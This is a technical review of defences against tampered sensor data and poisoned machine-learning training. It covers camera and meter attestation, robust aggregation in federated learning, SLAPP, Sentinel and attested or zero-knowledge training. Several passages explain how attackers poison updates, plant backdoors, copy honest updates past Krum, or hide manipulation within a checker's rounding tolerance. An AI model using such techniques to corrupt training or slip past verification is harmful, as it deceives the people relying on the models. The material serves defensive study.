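A protected sample takes 51.9 microseconds to reach the register. Reading the accelerometer over its slow serial bus accounts for 94% of that, and encryption and decryption together take 0.3 microseconds. In a run of 10,000 samples, the system handled 19,015 a second, 5.3% more than the same processor managed with ordinary software and no encryption. The gain probably comes from the fixed circuit, which spares the processor from handling the bus byte by byte, but Noori and Shepherd didn't test the circuit without encryption, so they can't separate the circuit's effect from the encryption's. The accelerometer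 produces only 100 new measurements a second, so the 19,015 figure measures the link's capacity.

The protection also expands a 4-byte value to 24 bytes, because the packet needs 4 more bytes for the sequence number and 16 for the tag. The design uses 5,104 lookup tables, compared with 1,954 in the unprotected system, and nearly all of the added logic is in the two encryption engines. Estimated power rises from 118 to 368 milliwatts, though the estimate comes from the chip-design software and nobody measured the board. An extra 250 milliwatts would add about 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year to a mains-powered meter's consumption, which is tolerable, but tripling the power could rule the design out for a small battery-powered sensor. A purpose-built chip would probably need less power than a programmable one.

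#### What it leaves to trust

SensorGuard-RV removes the driver from the trusted computing base after the handover, but Noori and Shepherd still trust the accelerometer, its wiring to the chip, the added circuits, the key and the setup firmware. Their threat model excludes physical attacks on the sensor or board, extraction of the key, and manipulation of the quantity being measured, so shaking the accelerometer by hand would still produce a valid packet.

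SensorGuard-RV also assumes that the program using the sample is trustworthy. It doesn't attest this program, and it relies on the processor's memory protection to keep other software away from the program's data. This weakens the paper's case against a simpler design, in which the same kind of memory protection would give a small trusted driver sole access to the sensor. The paper's objections are that the driver would still have to be trusted, that every memory setting would have to be right, and that some hardware can write to memory without passing those checks. These objections are fair for the path from the sensor to the register, but after that both designs depend on memory protection.

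The utility could not check a packet itself either, because *E* never leaves the chip. It would have to rely on the receiving program to report the sample honestly, so it would still need a proof of execution or some other attestation of that program. The tests were also fairly limited. On the board, the processor rejected packets with altered or incomplete tags and accepted valid ones afterwards. Noori and Shepherd describe no replay test on the board and have not formally verified their design, whereas VERSA's designers formally verified their monitor.

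### Giving the camera its own key

A car's camera may be connected to the computer that processes its images by several metres of cable. Exclusive control of the computer's end of the cable does little to protect the data if someone replaces the camera or inserts a device into the cable. The remedy is to give the sensor a key so that the computer can authenticate it as a component.

MIPI Alliance, an industry body, maintains CSI-2, the most widely used connection between image sensors and processors. In October 2024 it announced a Camera Security Framework for vehicles, which was meant to deal with illegitimate or substandard sensors, manipulated data and unauthorised access to images (MIPI Alliance, 2024). The sensor makers Sony, OmniVision and onsemi took part in the work, as did Nvidia, Mobileye and Bosch.

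The camera and the computer first authenticate and set up a secure session using SPDM, a general industry protocol. The sensor then adds tags to the image data, and the computer checks them. According to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, the protection runs from "silicon to silicon", so bridges and other components along the cable don't need to be trustworthy. A manufacturer can send one tag for a whole frame, which avoids the sixfold growth of SensorGuard-RV's tiny samples. Encryption is optional.

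At its highest level, the framework protects and encrypts the whole image. Lower levels protect only parts of it, the lowest has no integrity protection, and the level can change from one frame to the next. A company that trains a driving model on customers' footage would therefore learn little from hearing that a car supports the framework. It would need a record of which level applied to each frame, in a form that nobody could alter later.

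The original three specifications protected the images but not the commands to the camera. MIPI Alliance expected to finish a fourth by the end of 2024 but released it in December 2025, according to its *What's New in MIPI Security*. The fourth specification adds integrity protection and optional encryption to the I²C control channel, which carries the commands. Without it, someone could spoil the footage by changing the camera's settings while leaving every pixel's tag intact.

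MIPI Alliance planned to release version 1.1 of two of the specifications in mid-2026, followed by two companion documents. Version 1.1 would halve the number of handshake operations before secure video can start. Only members can read the security specifications, which makes outside scrutiny harder.

Suppliers have started to build for the standard. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, April 2026) introduced a ready-made security block from Synopsys that chip designers can add to their products. It went on sale that year, so it is probably still some way from reaching the cameras of cars on the road. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* also lists drones, robots and surveillance cameras as uses for the image-data specification.

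Authentication identifies a sensor by its key, so it would not reveal that someone had tampered with the sensor's analogue circuitry before installation. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes this kind of attack.

The table compares how three of the designs cope with different kinds of interference, assuming that the MIPI framework runs at its highest level.

| Interference | Fortress | SensorGuard-RV | MIPI framework |
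|---|---|---|---|
| Malware alters a reading on its way through the device's memory | blocked | blocked until the sample reaches the register | not covered once the image reaches the processor chip |
| Someone inserts a device between sensor and processor | not covered | not covered | blocked |
| Someone replaces the sensor | not covered | not covered | blocked |
| Someone manipulates the quantity being measured | not covered | not covered | not covered |

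### Joining the two protections

Fortress protects the reading inside the chip and the MIPI framework protects it on the way there, so it makes sense to combine them. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes doing this for cameras. Jang worries about what he calls "garbage in, gospel out", in which someone feeds computer-generated video into the camera input of a genuine phone and the phone signs it as its own footage.

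In the proposed design, the camera and the phone's main chip authenticate each other, and the camera encrypts and tags every frame. The frames go to a TEE, which checks and decrypts them, converts them to an ordinary image format and signs the result. Unsigned images never enter memory that the operating system can read. Jang designed the protected link independently and later found that the MIPI Alliance had standardised something similar. The MIPI framework lets a car's own computer verify that its input is authentic, whereas Jang wants a stranger who receives the file years later to be able to verify it.

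The TEE attaches a record to the image using C2PA, an open standard for documenting where media files come from. The record contains a hash of the image and a signature that the recipient can trace to the manufacturer. It can also include an attestation of the TEE's software and a statement that the camera passed authentication. A company assembling training data could use this record to reject images that came through an unprotected link.

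Jang has built only part of it. The prototype connected a Sony camera module to a Raspberry Pi through a programmable chip that computed the tags. One frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles, so video at 30 frames a second would need

10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles a second,

or a clock of at least 300 MHz, which was more than the module could manage on that chip. Jang concluded that the design needs dedicated encryption hardware. The TEE was outside the scope of the prototype, and the remaining work is a five-stage plan that ends with a secure capture mode on commercial phones.

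Some of the necessary hardware is already in phones. As evidence that the approach is practical, Jang cites Truepic's Foresight system, which uses Qualcomm's TEE and image processor to produce authenticated photos. Jang doesn't say whether that system also authenticates the camera module.

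## Can attestation keep poison out of federated learning?

The designs described so far send each reading to whoever trains the model, together with evidence of how the device produced it. In federated learning the readings never leave the device, and the server receives only the result of training on them. If malware tampers with the readings or the training, the server has no original data to check against, so the evidence has to cover the training too.

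### What the server sees

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google to train models on phone data that was too private or too bulky to collect. Training happens in rounds. For a load forecaster, one round would go like this:

1. The utility's server sends the current model to a random selection of meters. The model is a list of numbers called weights.
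2. Each meter adjusts the weights to fit its own household's readings.
3. The meter sends back the change it made to the weights, which is its update.
4. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the model.

The usual way to combine them is federated averaging, which gives more influence to meters with more data:

*g* = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) *g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the update from meter *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of examples it trained on, and *N* is the total for all the meters.

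Each number in an update depends on all of the household's readings, so the server usually can't reconstruct the readings to check them. If a forecast update suggests that a home uses almost no electricity in the evening, the family may be on holiday, or malware may have deleted the evening readings. Sending the readings to the server would give up the privacy that was the reason for using federated learning.

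McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server doesn't need to identify the device that sent an update, so devices could send updates anonymously. The simplest form of attestation prevents this because each proof is signed with a particular device's key.

### Comparing the updates

Averaging is very easy to attack. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no rule that adds up updates with fixed weightings can tolerate even one malicious participant. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything at all.) Suppose ten meters have the same amount of data, and nine of them propose raising one of the model's weights by 0.1. The tenth sends −2.9. The average is

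(9 × 0.1 − 2.9) / 10 = −0.2,

so the weight moves in the wrong direction, and the attacker could have produced any other result just as easily.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the single update that is closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. If there are *n* meters and at most *f* of them are malicious, the score of update *i* is

*s*ᵢ = Σ ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖², summed over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to *g*ᵢ,

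and the lowest score wins. With ten meters and *f* = 1, each score covers the seven nearest updates. An honest meter scores 0 because its seven nearest neighbours all propose the same change. The malicious meter is 3.0 away from everyone, so it scores 7 × 9 = 63 and has no effect on the model.

In practice people often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. They used it for years before *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it was robust.

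For each of the model's weights, the trimmed mean discards the *k* largest and *k* smallest proposals and averages the others. Since *k* must be at least the number of malicious meters, the method can only work if fewer than half of the meters are malicious. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle proposal for each weight.

All these rules compare the meters with one another, so the server has nothing of its own to judge them by. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small, clean dataset and compute its own update, *g*₀, in every round. Each meter then gets a trust score,

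*t*ᵢ = max(0, cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. The score is 1 if the meter's update points the same way as the server's, and 0 if it points the opposite way or at a right angle. The server rescales every update to the length of *g*₀, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one, and averages them with the trust scores as weightings.

Cao and colleagues tested their rule, FLTrust, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. FLTrust's error rate was 4%, and stayed there even when 60% of the participants were malicious and used an attack designed for FLTrust. The server needed fewer than 100 clean examples, but its dataset has to resemble the participants' data overall. A utility could build one from homes where its own engineers have checked the meter, but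 those homes would have to include a reasonable mix of flats, farms, holiday cottages and homes that charge electric cars.

### When honest homes differ

Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all assume that honest updates look alike. But McMahan and colleagues warned at the outset that one person's data won't represent the population. Electricity consumption is a good example.

Suppose 51 homes have gas heating and 50 have electric heating, and one model weight represents the effect of cold weather on consumption. Updates from the gas-heated homes leave the weight unchanged, and updates from the others raise it by 1. The average change is about 0.5. Krum and the median return 0, so the forecaster leaves out the effect of cold weather, even though nobody has attacked it.

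This example is adapted from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), which also reports tests of the problem on MNIST. With 20 honest participants holding similar data, Krum reached 98% accuracy. When the participants held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others, Krum fell to 90% and the median to 80%, while plain averaging stayed at 99%. The models trained with the robust rules had mostly learned the two or three most common digits.

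They then added attackers, five of the 25 participants, who only copied one honest participant's update. Krum still reached 90% when participants had similar data, but it dropped to 37% when their data differed, while plain averaging reached 93%. A copied update is an ordinary update, so comparing updates can't reveal which one is the copy. The result is more striking because MNIST models are unusually hard to poison, as *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports.

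One statistical defence, centred clipping, did well, keeping 92% accuracy under the copying attack. It limits how far any update can pull the average away from an earlier estimate. Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of *s*, and applies Krum or the median to the group averages. This divides the variance between honest inputs by *s*, but one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) adds that such fixes need more computation.

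The best guarantee they could prove has the form

E‖*ĝ* − *ḡ*‖² ≤ *c* δ ρ²,

where *ĝ* is the rule's output, *ḡ* is the average of the honest updates, δ is the malicious share of participants, ρ² measures how much honest updates differ from one another, and *c* is a constant. They also showed that no rule can do fundamentally better. If there are no attackers, or if all the homes are identical, the error is zero. Otherwise attackers can do more damage when the honest homes are more varied.

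In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of 15 attacks, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a progression from crude methods such as random noise, which Krum and the median handle well, to updates that stay within the normal spread of honest ones. These later attacks are harder to detect when the honest updates vary more.

### Why an ordinary proof of execution fails here

Attestation avoids the guesswork by having the device show how it produced the update. Proof-of-execution designs such as APEX don't work for this in federated learning. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes explain that they only cover functions that take no outside input and use no data from earlier runs.

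A training function starts from the model that the server sent, with settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. If malware substituted a different starting model, the approved training code would run correctly and still produce a bad update. The function also needs the readings that the meter has collected over several days. Each reading may have had a valid proof when the meter took it, but it has since been stored in ordinary memory, where malware could rewrite it.

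If the readings weren't private, the meter could simply send them to the server with each proof, and the server could sign them and send them back as input to the next run. In federated learning the server must not see the readings, so the meter has to protect them itself.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes therefore defined a proof of stateful execution. "State" means data that a device carries over from one run to the next, which here is the training dataset. If the verifier accepts a proof that function *F* ran with input *I* and state *S*, the two guarantees of an ordinary proof of execution still hold, and there are three more:

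- *F* used input *I* and started from *S*;
- the verifier learns nothing about *S* except what the output reveals;
- nobody has changed *S* since the last run that the verifier authorised.

The last condition links the proofs by requiring each run to start from exactly the data the previous run left. The server can therefore trace the dataset back to its beginning without seeing it.

### How SLAPP links the runs

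The SLAPP system uses the microcontroller version of TrustZone. The code that collects readings and trains the model stays outside the secure side, in ordinary memory. The secure side contains only three small functions.

**Execute** manages a run. It checks the server's signature on the request and makes sure that the request's counter is higher than the last one, so that nobody can replay an old request. It then switches off interrupts and computes

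*h* = H(program memory, *F*, *I*, counter),

where H is a hash function and "program memory" means all the code outside the secure side. Next it starts *F*. When *F* returns with output *O*, Execute signs H(*h*, *O*) with the device's key.

*F* must call **CheckState** to verify the dataset before using the stored readings. CheckState hashes the readings and compares the result with a hash that the secure side kept at the end of the last authorised run. If the two don't match, Execute does not sign.

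After *F* finishes changing the dataset, **SetState** saves the new hash. It works only during an authorised run in which CheckState has succeeded, so malware can't use it to approve its own dataset.

Malware could run *F* without going through Execute, but then there would be no proof. It could also replace *F* with a version that skips CheckState, but that would change the hash of the program memory. The server needs a copy of the approved code in advance, and someone has to check beforehand that *F* calls both functions at the right points and never switches interrupts back on.

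For the load forecaster, the utility would use SLAPP in three steps:

1. Setup. The meter proves that it ran a function that empties the dataset. Otherwise malware could fill the dataset with invented readings before collection starts.
2. Collect. Every hour, the meter proves that approved code took a reading and added it to the dataset. The server receives the proof but not the reading.
3. Train. The server sends the current model and the training settings. The meter trains on the dataset and returns the new weights with a proof.

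Suppose malware lowers Tuesday evening's readings on Wednesday morning. The secure side still has the hash of the dataset as it was after the last Collect, so CheckState fails at the next Collect and the server gets no valid proof. SLAPP would also stop the copying attack that defeated Krum. A compromised meter can send another meter's update but can't get it signed, because Execute signs only the output of its own run.

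The server also receives a proof for every Collect, so it can count them. If malware prevents the meter from recording certain hours, the server will at least detect that those hours are missing.

#### Statistics with added noise

The same method works for surveys in which each device randomises its answer before sending it, which is known as local differential privacy. A utility might want to know how many homes use 2 kWh in a given hour without learning the figure for any particular home. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes use the example of Basic RAPPOR, in which the meter adds random noise and the utility corrects for the noise's average effect across all the homes. The meter must store the noise it drew for each value and keep it secret from the utility, which could otherwise undo the randomisation. This record is private state, like a training dataset, and SLAPP protects it using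 only Setup and Collect.

Forged answers do more damage in such a survey than in an ordinary one. If *n* homes reply and *c* of the replies contain a particular value, the utility estimates the true share as

(*c* − (*q* + ½*f*(*p* − *q*))*n*) / ((1 − *f*)(*p* − *q*)*n*),

where *f*, *p* and *q* are probabilities that set the amount of noise. With *f* = 0.5, *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.25, the denominator is *n*/4, so one forged reply raises the estimate by as much as four real homes would. The server can't easily identify the forgery either, because many honest replies are wrong by design.

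### SLAPP on a meter

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built SLAPP on a development board with a 110 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 processor and 256 kilobytes of working memory, which is typical of a cheap device. They first timed a simple function that adds up sensor readings. A run took 0.67 seconds with symmetric keys, which the device and server share, and about 1 second with ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. It took about 20 seconds with a signature designed to resist quantum computers.

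They then connected the board to an energy-metering module and used it, with symmetric keys, to forecast load one hour ahead. The meter collected 120 hourly readings over five days and trained a neural network with a single layer of eight neurons. Each Collect took 682 milliseconds, but only 8 of those went into taking and storing the reading. Nearly all the rest went into authenticating the request and hashing the program memory. The training run took 3.8 seconds, including 3.1 for the training itself. Over the five days, the meter spent less than a minute and a half in total on Setup, 120 Collects and one training run.

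The SLAPP paper reports that SLAPP is less than 1% slower than putting all the code on the secure side. Because that alternative also hashes and signs, the comparison doesn't show how much time attestation adds. Compared with ordinary federated training runs of about 23 seconds on larger datasets, SLAPP added about 0.6 seconds, or 2.6%. Its much larger advantage over the alternative is that it puts less code on the secure side, 17.4 kilobytes instead of 71.3 for the forecaster. The server checked and combined the results of 500 devices in less than a second.

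Disabling interrupts is more of a problem. They stay off until Execute has signed the output, so the meter can do nothing else during several seconds of training. With the quantum-resistant signature, every reading would probably also block the meter for most of the 20 seconds. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest locking the relevant memory instead of disabling interrupts, but they didn't build this version.

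They simulated six attacks. Four were on the noisy survey:

- corrupting the code that initialises the stored state;
- corrupting the collection code after Setup;
- changing the stored state between runs;
- changing the final answer.

The other two attacks were on the forecaster. One changed the dataset before training, and the other changed the trained weights before they reached the server. SLAPP detected all six attacks. The case studies covered detection, speed and memory use, but not the accuracy of the resulting forecasts.

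### Does SLAPP really catch 100% of poisoning?

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes claim that SLAPP distinguishes poisoned data from authentic data with 100% true positive and true negative rates, even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The six tests, all of them attacks on things that the proof explicitly covers, couldn't establish such rates. The claim instead follows from the design, if "poisoned" means that software on the device altered the code, the dataset or the update, and if several assumptions are true.

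One assumption is that the function has no bug an attacker could exploit while it runs. The forecaster's version of SLAPP puts about 57 kilobytes of code and data outside the secure side, including a neural-network library. As in VECODI, an attacker who exploits a bug there can't reach the device's keys, so Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes don't include this code in the trusted computing base. But SLAPP would still sign an update corrupted through the bug, so the training code has to be trustworthy to prevent poisoning.

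They also assume nobody tampers with the hardware. The version that Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes released in June 2024 excludes physical attacks on the device. The 2025 version has the same timings and the same six attacks, but states more clearly that manipulating the sensor's environment is also out of scope. If interference makes a meter read six times too high, SLAPP will treat the reading as authentic.

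The true negative rate depends on the utility's record-keeping. The proof covers all the code outside the secure side, so if a meter missed the latest software update, its hash won't match the new approved value. The server would reject an uncompromised meter with accurate readings unless it had a record of which version that meter was running.

SLAPP is still useful against malware, which is probably the main way to poison a large number of meters at once, because meters of the same type tend to have the same vulnerabilities. It works however many meters are infected, whereas Krum and the trimmed mean fail once there are too many attackers. SLAPP can also handle varied homes, because it never compares them.

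For physical attacks, the 2025 version recommends adding a robust aggregation rule at the server. This brings back the problem of honest homes that differ, but in a milder form. In a hypothetical case where malware could have taken over 20% of the meters and physical tampering affects only 1%, stopping the malware with SLAPP would reduce δ from 0.20 to 0.01. The bound *c*δρ² would then be 20 times smaller, although the homes would be as varied as before. This seems to me a better argument for SLAPP than the claim of 100%.

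### Watching the training as it runs

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system designed for military drones and sensors, where an attacker may exploit a flaw in the device's software during training. Sentinel records how the training code behaves instead of assuming that it has no such flaws.

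The developer adds extra instructions to the training program. Whenever the program jumps to another part of its code or uses an important variable, these instructions notify a recorder inside the TEE. At the end of the round the TEE signs

H(route, variables, update, nonce).

Sentinel sends the server a record of the path the program took through its code, whereas C-FLAT condenses that path into one hash. Sending the path is practical because training repeats the same few steps, which keeps the record small. In the tests, the record took up 2 to 119 kilobytes, and the server took 2 to 6 milliseconds to check it.

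In Sentinel, the device makes the learning rate and the loaded dataset read-only before training begins, because they should stay fixed. The model's weights change during training, so the server checks that only the proper training step changed them.

#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 devices over 30 rounds, using two standard image datasets, FMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Each device had images from every category in half of the tests and from only half of the categories in the rest. The attackers either redirected the training program to malicious code or replaced the finished update.

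Some of these attacks planted a backdoor. Under Krum, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to between 97.8% and 99.9% of the test images with the trigger. Under Sentinel, the figure was 0% in all eight tests.

Krum is a poor baseline here because the attacks were versions of ones designed to defeat it. Plain averaging had attack success rates between 8.4% and 70.5%, lower than Krum's in every test. FLTrust is a fairer comparison. Its attack success rate was 0.1% in one test but 49.5% in another, so Sentinel still performs better.

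The zeros are a little odd. The model trained with Sentinel mislabelled about a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so one would expect a few of the images with triggers to get the attacker's label by accident, even without a backdoor. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the server rejected the update.

Other attacks simply tried to make the model worse. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy against these, which is true of all four tests on FMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is true of only one test out of four, as their own accuracy figures (in per cent) show:

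| Attack | Data across devices | Plain averaging | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected program | similar | 59.1 | 11.0 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| Redirected program | different | 57.5 | 6.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Replaced update | similar | 58.8 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| Replaced update | different | 56.0 | 84.0 | 65.5 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 |

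Krum's 88.5% and 84.0% are probably mistakes, because no other method got above 69% on CIFAR-10 in any test. Even without them, the median beats Sentinel in three of the four rows, though the margins are small and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs. The figures do show that Sentinel was consistent. It never fell below 64.8%, whereas the median dropped to 58.0% in one test and the trimmed mean to 49.5% in another.

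Sentinel lengthened training by between 8.7% and 20% on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and increased memory use by less than 1%.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that about 40% used only simple attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues used attacks that were sophisticated against Krum, but none targeted the dataset before training starts, where Sentinel is weakest.

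#### Before and after the data are loaded

If the malware lowers Tuesday evening's readings on Wednesday morning and the meter trains on Friday, Sentinel will load the altered file, make it read-only, and record a flawless training run. The server will then accept the update. SLAPP would have detected the change at the next Collect, because it has evidence of how every record entered the dataset and Sentinel has none.

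Suppose the readings are intact, but an attacker exploits a bug in the training code to redirect execution to malicious instructions elsewhere in the approved program. SLAPP may well sign the result, because the code in memory hasn't changed and the dataset is correct. Sentinel would detect that the program had taken a path it shouldn't have.

The two systems also differ in how much of the device must be trusted. SLAPP is designed to withstand an attacker who controls all the software outside the secure side. Sentinel depends on the privileged code that manages the device's memory, because this code keeps the dataset read-only. On a Raspberry Pi, that would normally include the core of the operating system, which is a lot of code to trust.

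A designer could in principle combine the two systems, using SLAPP's chain of proofs while the meter collects readings and Sentinel's recorder while it trains. Hardware makes this difficult for now, because SLAPP runs on a board with 256 kilobytes of working memory, while even the least demanding of Sentinel's test programs used about 600 megabytes, nearly all of it for the training software. Phones and vehicles could probably run both, but an ordinary electricity meter could not.

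## Does the evidence last from the device to the trained model?

With SLAPP, the meter that takes the readings also trains on them, so one device can produce all the evidence. Many companies prefer to collect the raw records and train a single model centrally. A utility that does this receives millions of signed readings, checks the signatures and pools the records. The meters' hardware has no control over the records after that, and the utility, or a contractor it hires to train the forecaster, has many chances to change them.

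### One hash for millions of readings

Ten thousand meters that report every hour produce 87.6 million readings a year. A regulator who wants to know which of them went into a forecaster can't sensibly check them one at a time. The utility can make this easier by publishing a single hash that commits it to the whole dataset, usually the root of a hash tree, or Merkle tree.

Take a dataset of eight records. The utility hashes each record to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

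*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ∥ *h*₂).

The utility then hashes the four results in pairs, and hashes the two results of that together to get a single hash, the root. Changing a digit in any record changes the root. To show that record 3 belongs to the dataset, the utility hands over the record and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and the one that covers records 5 to 8. The regulator uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. The number of hashes the utility must hand over grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. For 87.6 million readings it is 27, or 864 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

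Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, use a tree like this for the examples that adapt an existing language model to a new task. Each hash at the bottom of their tree is

H(*x* ∥ *y* ∥ metadata),

where *x* is the example and *y* is its label. The metadata give the example's source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. Because the label is in there too, nobody can change it after the trainer publishes the root.

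The trainer writes the metadata, though, so "source: meter 4417" is only a claim. A utility could include the meter's signed evidence in the metadata to connect the tree to the hardware. Without that evidence, the root commits the utility to its readings whether they are real or invented.

### Which data trained the model?

A root identifies a dataset but doesn't connect it to any model. For that, someone needs evidence about the training run.

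In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) link a model to its training data by training it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They assume that the company doing the training may be dishonest and controls everything on the machine except the TEE. The protected program hashes each data file while loading it, so nobody can swap the file between the check and the training. The TEE then signs a statement that binds the finished model to the dataset, the model's architecture and the training settings. Another protected program can test the model and sign its accuracy. Anyone can check these statements later without seeing the data.

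The attestation itself adds almost no training time. In the tests, hashing and signing added 0.32% to the shortest training run and 0.01% or less to the runs on larger datasets. But the baseline for these percentages is training inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, which is already very slow. A film-review classifier with about 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train, so the extra 0.12 seconds was negligible.

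#### Checking a GPU's work

Companies normally train on graphics processors (GPUs), and most of the GPUs they own have no TEE. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, published in September, let an ordinary GPU do the heavy work and have a TEE on the main processor check some of it. Their system is for differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. A training step goes like this:

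1. The GPU works out how each example in the batch would change the model, caps the size of each change and sends the average to the TEE.
2. The TEE secretly decides, with probability *p*, whether to check this step. If so, it recomputes the average from the same examples.
3. The TEE adds random noise for privacy and updates the model.

A failed check stops the run, and the TEE certifies the model only after every check has passed. If the trainer cheats on *M* steps, the chance of detection is

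1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

If each step is checked with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of checking at least one tampered step is 10% when one step was tampered with, 41% when five were and 99.5% when 50 were. On language tasks, checking a tenth of the steps made training between 4.4% and 14.9% slower than on an unchecked GPU. Training entirely inside the TEE would have taken about eight or nine times as long.

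The two processors round numbers differently, so their results never match exactly and the TEE has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest trainer could hide small manipulations among them. The TEE therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large. For one family of models, Ge and colleagues estimate that this limits hidden manipulation to the equivalent of about 9.5 fully manipulated steps, with at most a 5% chance that more gets through.

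They accept missing fewer than 50 manipulated steps because 50 steps barely improved the model's accuracy in their tests. That makes sense if the trainer is cheating to get a more accurate model than the privacy noise allows. But they didn't test whether a few dozen steps would be enough for a contractor to plant a backdoor.

#### Proof without trusted hardware

Akgül and colleagues' system, published in October 2025, uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of a TEE. These proofs let a verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing the data in it. The trainer publishes the dataset's root and hashes of the starting model and the training rules. It then proves for each training step that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the rules. The system combines these proofs into one that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

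Producing the proofs takes much longer. Ge and colleagues report that earlier proofs of private training could slow it down more than a thousandfold, even for a model with 10 million parameters. Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by freezing the original model and training only small matrices added to it, but each step still took 16.8 seconds to prove on a server with several GPUs, or 31.2 seconds with larger matrices. One pass through their 200,000 main examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about 14.6 hours.

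#### Where the evidence starts

All three systems take the dataset as given. To establish its origin, Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside organisations that the verifier trusts. In the GPU system, the TEE recomputes steps with the same records as the GPU. If someone poisoned those records beforehand, both processors get the same result and the check passes.

Akgül and colleagues defend against a trainer who breaks the published rules, not against false source data. For example, their dataset includes 5,000 text descriptions of radio-sensor readings that they made up to test their rules on sensitive data. They tagged these as synthetic, but the proofs would have been just as valid if they had tagged them as real measurements.

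If meters signed their readings, a protected program could fill this gap by checking every signature before training and including the result in the signed statement. None of the three systems does this, and tools for attested training are still immature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AICert, a tool for verifiable training, but notes that it was still under development in August 2025 and warns against using it in production.

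### What happens between upload and training

Companies rarely train on data exactly as it arrives. A utility might convert units, estimate missing hours, remove absurd values and add the outdoor temperature. A company training a driving model will shrink the images and add mirrored copies. Each step weakens the link to the device's signature in a different way.

| Step | Effect on the signed data | What new evidence has to cover |
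|---|---|---|
| Resizing images or rescaling readings | the values change, so the signature no longer verifies | the original, the code and the result |
| Filtering | the remaining records still verify, but the dataset has a new root | the filtering rule and what it removed |
| Merging | each example now includes data from another source | the origin of the added data |
| Augmentation | the dataset gains examples that no device recorded | the originals, the code and its random choices |
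| Labelling | each example gains an answer that the device didn't sign | who or what supplied the answer |

The general remedy is to run each step in a TEE that signs

(H(input), H(code), H(output)).

A verifier can then follow the chain by checking that each step's input hash equals the previous step's output hash. A single unattested step breaks the chain. If an employee deletes a few rows of the dataset in a spreadsheet and saves it, the next step may be fully attested, but there is no evidence of where its input came from.

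Doing as much as possible in one place is simpler. Laminator hashes the data files first and then prepares the data inside the same TEE that trains the model, so one signed statement covers both preparation and training. If those files are the meters' original signed records, the evidence has no gap between the records and the trained model. The metadata in Akgül and colleagues' tree name the preparation code, but their proofs begin with the prepared examples and don't show that this code produced them.

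Even a complete chain shows only which code ran, so it gives no protection against a badly chosen filter. Suppose a utility discards any reading above 8 kWh as a fault. That would catch the 9.68 kWh reading in the earlier example, but it would also remove genuine readings from a home that charges an electric car while the heating is on, and the TEE would still sign the result.

### Who vouches for the labels?

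A load forecaster's labels are meter readings, so they can have the same evidence as any other reading. Other labels often come from a person, and these labels have no sensor output to attest. For example, someone marks the pedestrians in a camera image, or an inspector reports that a customer has bypassed the meter.

The person can sign the label, which shows who supplied it and prevents others from changing it, but a signature doesn't make the label correct. Someone trying to poison a theft detector could leave every meter reading unchanged and label a few thieves as honest customers, and all the meters' evidence would remain valid.

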